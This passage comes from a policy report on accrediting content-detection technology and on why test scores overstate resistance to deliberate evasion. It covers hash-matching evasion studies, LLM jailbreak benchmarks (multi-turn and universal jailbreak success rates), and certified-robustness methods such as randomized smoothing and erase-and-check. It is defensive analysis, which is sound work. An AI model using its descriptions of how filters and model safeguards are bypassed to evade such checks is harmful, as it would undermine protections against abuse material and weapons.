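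The law now permits access to child abuse images in defined cases, but few organisations are eligible to handle them, and Ofcom would have needed formal agreements with those organisations. The consultants' interviewees preferred to store the material on the tester's premises, although cloud storage is legal, and some wanted it to stay in the UK. The consultants said Ofcom could hand the tests to a third party, give developers remote access to a test system, or run each product in a closed environment that Ofcom managed. They thought child abuse material probably required a tightly controlled environment, and that terrorist and harmless content allowed more freedom.

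Their cost estimates for the whole scheme were as follows:

| | Set-up year | Each later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Independent testing makes the set-up year about five times as expensive and roughly doubles the running costs. The ranges are very wide, unsurprisingly, because the survey had seven responses and Ofcom had not yet chosen a design. The consultants expected 40 to 80 applicants in each period, so the extra set-up cost could be as low as £12,000 per applicant or as high as about £190,000. Cost looks like a weak reason for a regulator to give up independent results at the lower figure, but it is a serious one at the higher figure, especially if Ofcom recovered it through fees. The consultants also warned that testing might put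 developers off, and potential applicants told them that their interest depended on whether accreditation would bring in business.

Leakage is hard to avoid if the legal supply of material is small, because the developers' suppliers and the testers may draw on the same collections. Each reuse of a shared test set also gives developers another chance to learn what is in it. Ofcom's consultation covered ways to update the test data over time.

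An audit mainly leaves these difficulties to the developer, who has to find lawful data, pay for the tests and keep the test data separate. This is cheaper for Ofcom, but the assessor then has to trust tests that it did not run. Ofcom comes close to admitting this problem in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), in an annex that replies to consultation responses. Several respondents had asked for common test data. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads UK policing of serious and organised crime, said that testing every product on the same data, including real abuse images, could help people trust the results. Videntifier, which makes matching tools, suggested a standard test database. Ofcom replied that even if it required particular datasets in an audit, it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly or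 had processed the data to make their products look more accurate.

That is a good argument against requiring developers to use a common dataset when they run their own tests. It applies at least as strongly to the approach Ofcom adopted, in which developers also choose the data. Having somebody else run the tests would remedy dishonest testing, but Ofcom rejected that option.

The audit has some protection against this. Full marks on overall performance require independent verification, and a senior person at the company must sign off the application form. An audit also covers things that a day of testing would miss, such as whether the developer checks each update before releasing it. Some independent testing could return later, because Ofcom says it will consider whether to have the technology tested for compatibility with the platform before issuing a notice. It hasn't said whether such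 a test would include attempts to evade the detector.

### What respondents objected to

Campaign groups and platforms mostly objected to the scanning itself. The Internet Society, Big Brother Watch, the Open Rights Group and X, among others, argued that accreditation took too little account of human rights, and some wanted it to include a human rights impact assessment. REPHRAIN, a framework from a government-funded project for evaluating tools that counter child abuse material in encrypted services, offered a model because it includes such an assessment.

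Ofcom answered that its own principles closely match REPHRAIN's on performance, fairness and maintenance. It agreed that an impact assessment is necessary but wants to do it when considering whether to issue a notice, because at the accreditation stage it doesn't know which service will use the product or on what content. It gave much the same answer on data protection, adding that the Act requires it to consider the risk of breaching privacy law before it issues any notice.

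The disagreement is stronger over end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. The platform's servers cannot check such messages, so a provider that received a notice for an encrypted service would have to run the detector on users' devices or weaken the encryption. Chayn, a charity that responded to the consultation, thought the scheme had too few safeguards against new security risks for users. Other respondents wanted the scoring to count the harm that scanning technology might introduce, including the risk that someone could reconstruct images from the fingerprints used for matching.

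Ofcom replied that accreditation doesn't assess the risks a technology poses in a particular deployment, and that it would weigh those risks before issuing a notice. In the 2024 consultation, Ofcom took no view on whether any available technology could work in an encrypted service.

Dealing with all this later is sensible because the risks depend on the service, but it means developers don't get to address the problems early, a drawback X raised in relation to other laws. A company could spend months getting a product accredited and then find that Ofcom cannot lawfully or proportionately require anyone to use it. Encryption also matters for evasion, because the detector may have to run on a user's own phone, where a skilled attacker can study a copy in private. Evidence from a detector on a company's servers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would resist evasion on a phone.

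The NCA and Ofcom said less about evasion itself. The NCA wanted products to adapt as offenders change their methods. Ofcom agreed that the comments on robustness had merit and said that its objectives already covered many of them. One of the sample questions is about the process developers use to respond to new kinds of altered input, but a developer with an orderly process can still update its product more slowly than offenders change their methods.

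Cyacomb, which makes detection tools, suggested that Ofcom might accredit hash matching in general. Ofcom insisted on accrediting individual products, because the standards are meant to establish that a particular developer has taken steps to make its technology accurate. It also declined to accredit databases of known images alongside the products. This is an important omission for hash matching, because even an excellent tool will miss most of what it is supposed to catch if its database is poor or outdated.

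The NCA identified a similar gap and suggested that assessors might need to examine a platform's whole process, since several tools working together can affect the result. Ofcom again preferred to look at the setting when it considers a notice.

### Has Ofcom accredited anything yet?

Ofcom had issued no notices when it reported to Parliament in February 2026 on the previous year, and the regime was not yet in operation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. No one could have accredited a product before the government published the standards on 4 September.

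The feasibility study expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up, and each accreditation to take another 4 to 9 months. If work began the day the standards came out, the first accredited product would arrive between July 2027 and August 2028. Ofcom may have started preparing earlier, but an accreditation within the first few months would be far quicker than the consultants thought possible. Ofcom could require a provider to use a specific product only after the product was accredited, and it would still have to send the provider a warning notice and consider the response.

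Ofcom announced tougher requirements for sites and apps on 16 November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). They extend the use of hash matching and require certain services to use automated tools to find previously unidentified abuse material, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. The duties should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them. These rules apply to groups of services and are separate from notices to single providers, so some platforms may well be running classifiers for new abuse images before Ofcom has accredited one.

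Ofcom is also considering whether to direct certain services to use specific technologies that it considers effective, and plans to consult on this in 2027. The audit could help Ofcom judge which technologies are effective, but Ofcom would also need to know how often each product detects the content and how well it withstands deliberate evasion. The audit, as drafted in May, sets no minimum for either.

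## Why does a good test score say little about deliberate evasion?

Suppose a British or American standard did require a filter to flag at least 99% of prohibited items. A laboratory could check this with a few hundred items, and a pass would be solid evidence about items like those in the test. But people trying to evade the filter will look for items unlike those tested.

### How many items does a clean test need?

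In the simplest test, the laboratory picks *n* prohibited items at random, runs them through the filter, and passes the filter only if it flags every one. If the filter's true detection rate is *d*, it passes with probability *dⁿ*.

A filter that detects exactly 99% of items would flag 100 in a row about 37% of the time, so flagging 100 in a row proves little. It would flag 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse filter would do so even less often. If a filter flags 299 in a row, either its detection rate is at least 99% or the laboratory has seen a fluke that had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this showing a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

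In general, the laboratory needs the smallest *n* for which *dⁿ* is no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *d*

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, a good approximation is 3 divided by the miss rate. The exact numbers are:

| Detection rate to show | Random prohibited items needed, with no miss |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each extra nine requires about ten times as many test items, which is a serious obstacle when the legal supply is small. The same rule applies to false alarms. To show a false positive rate below one in 95,000, the figure from the invented example in the first section, a laboratory would need to test about 285,000 harmless items without a false alarm, though harmless items are easy to find.

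Good filters often fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true detection rate of 99.5% would fail the 299-item test 78% of the time. The laboratory can allow one miss if it tests 473 items, or two if it tests 628, and still support the same claim of 99% detection. With two misses allowed, the 99.5% filter passes 39% of the time instead of 22%.

The laboratory also has to settle the test in advance and report the result whether the filter passes or fails. A filter that detects exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-item test by luck. If its maker repeats the test up to twenty times, drawing a fresh sample each time, the chance of passing at least once is 64%. An auditor who saw only the passing result could not know about any earlier failures.

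Finally, the items have to be separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier example, a developer makes ten altered versions of each of 500 gun files and gets 5,000 results. But a filter that recognises one version of a file will probably recognise most of the others, so an assessor may learn little more from the 5,000 results than from 500.

### What happens when the material changes?

The calculation assumes that the items a filter processes in use come from the same population as the test items, in the same proportions. This assumption can fail even if nobody attacks the filter.

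Deepfake detectors, which try to identify images, videos and recordings made or altered with AI, are a good example. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites and in 52 languages, all flagged by people as possibly fake during 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection site for journalists and fact-checkers that later opened to the public, and the rest came from social media. Seven people labelled each item as real or fake, and left out any they could not settle.

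The researchers then ran nine freely available detectors, three for each medium, on this material and on the test sets from the detectors' original publications. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Medium | Three free detectors, original tests (average AUC) | Same detectors, 2024 material (average AUC) | Best commercial detector, 2024 material (AUC) |
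| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The free detectors were nearly perfect on their original tests but close to guessing on the new material. One image detector flagged 94% of the fakes in its original tests but only 29% of the new ones. The commercial detectors did much better, but none reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues considered 90% achievable because their human labellers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten.

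Part of the drop comes from how they collected the material. People tend to upload things they can't judge for themselves, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than ordinary traffic does. But difficulty is not the whole explanation. When the researchers retrained the free audio detectors on 60% of the new material, the average AUC on the remaining 40% rose to 0.90. The detectors could handle most of these recordings once they had seen others like them. (The audio scores are somewhat flattering, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some recordings.)

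Even the retrained audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music. People often add music to deepfakes, perhaps just because it sounds better. A new gun design or image generator could also make other filters less accurate, even if nobody intended to evade them.

Known material is also a biased sample. A test collection can include only the prohibited items that police, moderators and existing detectors have found. If the items they missed are also harder for a new classifier to detect, the test will overstate the classifier's detection rate, and a larger sample from the same collection won't correct this.

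Reusing training files in a test, which the first section warned against, can inflate the score by several points. Suppose 400 of a test's 1,000 prohibited items were also in the training data. The classifier flags all 400 but only 85% of the other 600. The maker reports a detection rate of 91%, but the rate on new material is 85%. Publishing a test makes this more likely, because its items can end up in later training data even if no developer means to cheat. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2026) argues that publication often contaminates AI benchmarks this way.

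All these problems have ordinary remedies, such as testing on fresh material, keeping test sets secret and retesting often. These remedies work reasonably well as long as the material being filtered changes for reasons unrelated to the filter.

### From the average item to the worst one

A detection rate is an average, and an attacker needs only one altered file that passes and still works.

Imagine 1,000 gun files, each with 100 altered versions that would still print a working part. Filter A misses every version of ten files and catches every version of the other 990. Filter B misses one version of each file. Both filters miss 1,000 of the 100,000 versions, so both have a 99% detection rate, and a laboratory that tests versions at random can't tell them apart.

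The filters are very different for someone who wants to print one particular gun. Filter A stops that person completely for 990 of the 1,000 files, while Filter B can't stop anyone who finds a version it misses. A claim about evasion should therefore be based on worst-case performance, which here means the share of files for which the filter catches *every* usable version. If the laboratory measured that instead, Filter A would score 99% and Filter B would score zero.

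Even Filter A is weak against someone who will accept any gun, because they can switch to one of the ten files it always misses. The worst case therefore depends on both the filter and what the attacker wants.

Filter B's weakness would not matter much if nobody could find the version that passes. How long that takes depends on the chance of success per try and on the number of tries. If each try has a 1% chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is:

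1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

| Chance of success per try | 200 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

An attacker who makes 299 independent tries against the filter in the top row has a better than 95% chance of getting through at least once. The zero-miss rule gives the same number because both use the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. So a test of 299 items with no misses supports a claim of 99% detection, but a filter that only just meets that claim will probably fail at least once in 299 independent tries.

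Real tries are rarely independent. Sending the same file twice normally gets the same result, and 200 similar alterations may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, one attacker in a hundred has an approach that always works and the rest have approaches that never do, so the success rate is 1% after one try and still 1% after 200. As long as attackers learn nothing from their failures, an average chance of 1% per try gives a success rate between 1% and 87% after 200 tries.

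But a person who sees which alterations a filter rejects can adjust the next one, and the success rate can then rise above 87%. The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the setting. An online service can suspend an account after a series of suspicious requests, while the owner of a printer with a built-in filter can keep trying at home unnoticed.

### What do scores look like under attack?

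Older research on image matching found a particularly large gap. Hash matching can find near copies of an image because it uses perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that change only slightly when the image does. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested five hashing methods, using ordinary photographs in place of illegal ones. The researchers built a database of 100,000 images, picked 1,000 of them, and tried to alter each one so that the system would not match it to the original. They did this ten times with different images.

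Four of the methods failed to match any of the 10,000 altered copies to its original, and the fifth matched one. The copies generally looked very similar to the originals. The methods were designed to tolerate ordinary changes, so a test that used only resized and blurred copies would not have revealed this failure.

A looser threshold was a poor remedy. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent images a system would flag on WhatsApp each day, assuming users shared 4.5 billion images. For PDQ, a method from Facebook, the estimate rose from about 1 million a day at the tightest threshold they tried to about 1.6 billion at the loosest. With a database of 500,000 images, the loosest threshold still missed 23% of the altered copies. It caught most of the rest only because they happened to resemble other images in the database.

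The attackers in this study could compute the fingerprint of any image as often as they liked, which is realistic when the matching runs on a user's phone but less so when it runs on a company's servers. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on the risks of scanning people's devices, reports that other researchers have evaded server-side matching with only a limited number of queries. It also reports that a change to an image that defeats one hashing method is likely to defeat many others, so combining several methods may add less protection than it seems to.

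Work on AI models has produced similar results. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people attack several defences through multi-message conversations. These attacks succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests, while automated single-message attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and co-authors reported that published defences fared far worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, than in their original evaluations.

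Results from papers like these are hard to compare because each paper tends to use its own requests and its own definition of success. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, avoids this problem by testing the same requests twice, once in plain form and once altered by known jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for eight AI models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm, and counted eleven attacks towards the results. The scoring rules came from AILuminate, the consortium's ordinary safety benchmark.

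| Type of request | Unsafe responses, plain requests | Unsafe responses, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven types | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The overall rise was 7.57 percentage points, but the change was larger in the categories that matter most here. The models were much better at refusing plain requests about weapons than plain requests for sexual content, but under attack the two rates were almost equal. Across all eleven types, the highest rate was thirteen times the lowest for plain requests, but only about one and a half times the lowest under attack. Using the plain scores to pick the safest categories would therefore have revealed little about how those categories would hold up under attack.

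These figures are still averages. The two most effective categories of attack produced unsafe responses 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, nearly double the overall rate, and an attacker would start with those. The benchmark also gave each attack a single message, with no chance to adapt after a refusal. A determined attacker could therefore succeed much more often.

The measurements also have problems. The plain rate for weapons corresponds to only 7 unsafe responses out of 192, which came from 24 requests put to eight models. An AI judge labeled the responses as safe or unsafe. When the researchers compared its labels with human ones, it had passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

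The second error rate cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for models that never misbehaved, and the reported rate under attack was less than half that. The judge presumably made fewer mistakes in the main run, perhaps because many of the responses were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, but its error rate there is unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. The rise from 3.65% to 17.85% is large enough that there probably was an increase, but differences of two or three points may not be real.

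Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have detected the attacks, misinterpreted the altered requests, or given responses that confused the judge. An attacker would send the plain request if altering it made it less likely to succeed, so each model's worst-case score should be at least as bad as its score on plain requests.

The same reasoning applies to tests of persistence, where neither a single-message score nor a long-conversation score is a safe basis for a certificate on its own. The technology company Cisco (2026), which sells AI security tools, compared single messages with longer conversations for 15 commercial models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), about 18% of single-message attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 73% of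 the longer ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%. But Amazon's three Nova models did better against the longer attacks, one of them by almost 35 percentage points. A persistent attacker can always fall back on a single message, so the longer test had clearly missed attacks that worked on the Nova models.

MLCommons and Cisco mainly measured how well models refuse, but a service may also put a separate misuse classifier around its model. Maple and colleagues expect such systems to resist attacks better than models alone, and Anthropic's trials of its own classifiers (described in the section on attackers' effort) give some support to this. The size of the drop on these benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a well-protected service resists evasion. The ordinary score is an even poorer guide, because it is measured without an attacker.

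Developers who know which attacks a benchmark contains can train a system to reject those particular attacks, which will improve its score without making it much harder to beat with new ones. MLCommons keeps its exact attacks and prompts secret for this reason, and also to avoid helping attackers. If a regulator published a standard set of evasion tests, makers and critics could check the tests for themselves, but the results would soon become less informative.

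### Does it matter if most offenders are unskilled?

Supporters of filters can argue that most offenders are unskilled and will give up when a filter blocks an ordinary file. This argument is weak if one skilled person can share a bypass that the rest can easily use, as discussed in the section on printers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyberattack-related jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it rates how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that took an expert months to discover but works by pasting in a paragraph would rate as hard to discover but easy to deploy, and the deployment rating is the one that matters for unskilled offenders.

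A bypass also has to work on more than one item to be worth sharing. In July, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading AI models for such bypasses. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines a "universal jailbreak" as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological or cyber threats. The testers tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques on each model. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

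Some of these took no skill to find. Of the 1,000 combinations that software assembled at random, 63 worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. That is a success rate of 1.8% per try even for Gemini, so an attacker making random tries of this kind could expect to find one in about 56 tries. The results for Claude and GPT show that reusable bypasses are not equally easy to find everywhere. They don't show that none exist, since the search covered only known techniques. (What a failed search can tell an assessor is the subject of a later section.)

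A little algebra shows how sharing changes the value of a test score. Let *m* be the share of unaltered items that the filter misses, *s* the share of offenders who have the bypass, and *b* the share of their items that get through when they use it. If everyone sends the same number of items, the share of prohibited items that get through is:

(1 − *s*)*m* + *sb*

If the bypass works 90% of the time, two filters with different test scores compare as follows:

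| Offenders who have the bypass | Items that get through, filter with 95% detection | Items that get through, filter with 99% detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 45.5% |

When offenders don't share a bypass, a filter with 99% detection lets through a fifth as many items as one with 95% detection. When half of offenders have the bypass, the better test score makes almost no difference. It takes little sharing for the score to stop being informative, and a better score becomes misleading sooner. For the 99% filter, the bypass causes as many failures as all the ordinary misses once about one offender in 90 has it, compared with about one in 19 for the 95% filter.

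So the reply about unskilled offenders holds when *s* stays small. That could happen if each bypass works on only one file, if using a bypass takes nearly as much skill as finding it, or if the finder has a reason to keep it secret. A criminal group might do so if it expects the operator to close any bypass that becomes public. An operator can also keep *s* small by noticing a new bypass and closing it within hours, which is easier on a company's servers than on printers that their owners never update.

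The reply fails when a bypass is easy to use, works on many items, and reaches offenders faster than the operator can respond. Gun designs look vulnerable to this because somebody only has to replace a file in an online collection with an altered one, and later users may not even know they are evading a filter. The average detection rate on last year's files would then describe files that people no longer print.

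How much harm one success can do also matters. If a filter stops 80% of unskilled people from printing guns or sharing abuse images, it may prevent a lot of harm even though the other 20% get through. But a single user who gets help with a biological weapon could cause most of the harm the filter was meant to prevent. In that case, an average over users is a poor measure even if users share nothing with each other.

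## Can resistance to evasion be proved mathematically?

A mathematical proof can cover every altered file of a certain kind, including those no attacker has thought of yet, whereas a laboratory can test only the altered files that somebody has made. Researchers can already supply such proofs for some classifiers. A classifier has certified robustness at a particular item when researchers have proved that no change within a stated distance alters its decision.

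If the classifier flags a gun file, it must also flag every other file within that distance of it, however an attacker produced it. Researchers call this result a certificate. This report uses "robustness proof" instead, to avoid confusion with the certificate an assessor issues for a product. The distance the proof covers is the certified radius.

### Randomized smoothing

The best-known method, randomized smoothing, wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much the vote can guarantee. Take a picture, which a computer can store as a list of numbers from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The procedure has four steps:

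1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on each noisy copy and count its answers. The most common answer is the decision of the new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound *pA* on the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer for a random noisy copy, and an upper bound *pB* on the probability that it gives the runner-up.
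4. Compute the certified radius *R*:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. *R* is a straight-line distance, which mathematicians call the ℓ2 norm. The distance between two pictures is calculated by subtracting their numbers one by one, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

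A filter has only two possible outputs, so *pB* is 1 − *pA* and the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*pA*). If σ is 0.5 and the classifier flags at least 99% of noisy copies, then *R* = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance *D* that is small compared with σ, most noisy copies of the new picture could equally have come from the old one, so the classifier's results on the old picture limit how much the share it flags can change. Cohen and colleagues found the classifier for which the move lowers that share the most, and even that classifier flags at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *D*/σ) of the noisy copies. In the example, this minimum is 91% after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1.0. It reaches 50% at 1.16, where the vote could go the other way.

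This argument does not depend on how the classifier works inside. A review, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), derives the same radius in another way, again using only the classifier's answers. An outside laboratory could therefore check the radius without seeing the maker's code. But the proof applies to the smoothed classifier, so the product has to run the vote on every item it checks.

The vote also has to be large. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that the procedure would overstate a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius this supports is about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that a classifier sorts into 1,000 categories, they got these results:

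| Certified radius | Photographs classified correctly, with proof | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls. Each proof took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. An everyday decision needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

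A standard could use the same idea to require a certified detection rate, meaning the share of prohibited test items that the filter flags with a certified radius of at least, say, 1.0. This would be the worst-case measure from the previous section, restricted to small changes. The usual sampling limits still apply, because each proof covers only one test item and the laboratory must generalise from its sample to untested items.

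The standard would also have to specify what the filter does when the smoothed classifier abstains because the vote is too close to tell which answer is ahead. An attacker can force an abstention with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. If the filter lets abstentions through, the attacker succeeds without contradicting the proof. Flagging abstentions closes this gap but causes more false alarms. In one ImageNet test, the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

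### How large are the certified changes?

With a certified radius of 1.0, the proof covers an attacker who changes one number in the picture across its full range, or 1,000 numbers by about 3% of the range each. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 numbers. Brightening the whole picture by one step on a scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice, moves it by about 1.5, which is outside the certified radius. The classifier will probably still classify the brighter picture correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

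Newer methods have improved on the 2019 results. Randomized smoothing is still one of the two leading approaches for this kind of distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The other is the Lipschitz network, whose design limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this design to image models with billions of parameters. A Lipschitz network's guarantees have no chance of error, whereas smoothing can give a false proof, typically in fewer than 0.1% of cases. *LipNeXt* calls even that rate unacceptable for security. For a content filter, it seems minor compared with whether the radius covers what attackers will do.

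The largest recent figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which measures distance by adding up the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, one version of the method reaches a certified accuracy of 81% at radius 3.0, while the best earlier method in the comparison reaches 29%. The new method achieves this partly by replacing the network with a simpler approximation near each picture, so an assessor should ask whether the proof holds for the real network or only for the approximation. Even a radius of 3.0 is small, since brightening a whole CIFAR-10 picture by one step in 255 is a change of about 12 by this measure.

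For printers, the closest work is on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) presents a classifier that splits each cloud into 32 smaller ones. The classifier did better than randomized smoothing at every size of change its developers tested.

These proofs cover small movements of the points, but small movements of many points add up. Suppose a file describes a part of length 1 with 1,024 points. Sliding the part sideways by 0.01 moves every point by 0.01, which adds up to a distance of 0.32 (0.01 × √1,024). A filter can undo this change by centring each object before classifying it, but someone has to anticipate each such change and write the correction for it.

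### Erase-and-check, a proof for text

Text can't be altered by tiny amounts the way an image can be made slightly brighter, so proofs for text count changed pieces instead. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) considered attackers who add distracting material to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words). It runs an ordinary classifier on the full prompt and on every version produced by a permitted way of erasing up to *d* tokens. If the classifier flags any of these versions, the filter flags the prompt.

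Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a request that the classifier would normally flag. When the filter erases the last 15 tokens, it recovers the original request, and the classifier flags it regardless of what the added tokens were. So for any addition of up to *d* tokens, the filter's detection rate is at least as high as the classifier's rate on the original requests.

A laboratory can measure the guaranteed rate by testing the classifier on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2, a general language model, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a smaller model they had trained for the task. By the rule for tests with no misses, detecting all 120 supports a claim of about 97.5% detection with 95% confidence, for requests like those in the test.

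The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end (*d* = 20), the filter needs 21 checks. If the attacker may scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the filter has to check every combination of tokens that might have been added. With up to six added tokens, this takes about 60,000 checks for a prompt of 20 tokens and 18 million for one of 50. In the experiments, the average time per prompt with DistilBERT rose from 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions that skip most of the checks, but these have no guarantee.

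Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. When checking for additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the filter wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. In the earlier example of a million items with 100 prohibited, a 2% rate means about 20,000 false alarms. When the filter had to consider additions anywhere in the prompt, false alarms increased quickly with Llama 2 but stayed below 2% with DistilBERT, probably because DistilBERT's training included safe prompts with pieces missing.

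The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing tokens cannot recover the original, so the proof doesn't apply. Later papers, such as *CluCERT* (2025) and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), pursue proofs for other changes to a model's input and for whole conversations.

### Distance is a poor measure of function

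The measures above compare shapes, but similarity in shape doesn't always match similarity in function. An S-shaped hook and a straight peg on a flat plate will both hold a coat, but their shapes are far apart by any of these measures, so a robustness proof for the hook doesn't cover the peg. Two door keys that differ by half a millimetre in one cut are almost the same shape, but only one of them opens the door.

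A robustness proof for a prohibited file *x* shows that the filter flags every file within distance *R* of *x*. A regulator wants proof that the filter flags every file that does the same job as *x*. As the coat hooks show, files that do the same job can be much farther than *R* from *x*. The keys show that files within *R* may do a different job, or none.

Increasing the radius doesn't solve this. If a harmless file lies at distance 0.4 from a prohibited one, and the filter classifies both correctly, the prohibited file can't have a proven radius above 0.4, because the filter would then have to flag the harmless file too. Every harmless look-alike therefore limits the radius that can be proved, and when a gun part has exactly the same shape as a wall hook, the limit is zero.

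Researchers took their idea of an attacker from image recognition, where the attacker usually wants a change too small for people to notice. Someone who uploads a gun file doesn't need to hide the changes, because nobody else has to find the altered file convincing. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about harmful prompts.

Small changes do matter for copies of known images, because somebody sharing an abuse image wants to keep it recognisable. A robustness proof with a large enough radius would rule out failures like those Jain and his co-authors found in hash matching, though the filter might still miss a cropped or rotated copy.

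A second problem, which Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, is that a certified radius measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision, not whether the present decision is right. A filter that lets every file through has an unlimited certified radius for every file. More realistically, if an attacker uploads a gun file that already gets past the classifier, the filter may well compute a large radius around it, which proves only that the wrong decision is stable.

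An assessor can avoid this trap during a test by starting from files known to be prohibited. Once the filter is in use, it receives only what people upload, and a large radius is no evidence that an upload hasn't been altered to evade it. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where not to search for a successful evasion, so a filter shouldn't reveal them. They worry that talk of guarantees will lead operators to drop other precautions.

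### Can a filter judge content by its meaning?

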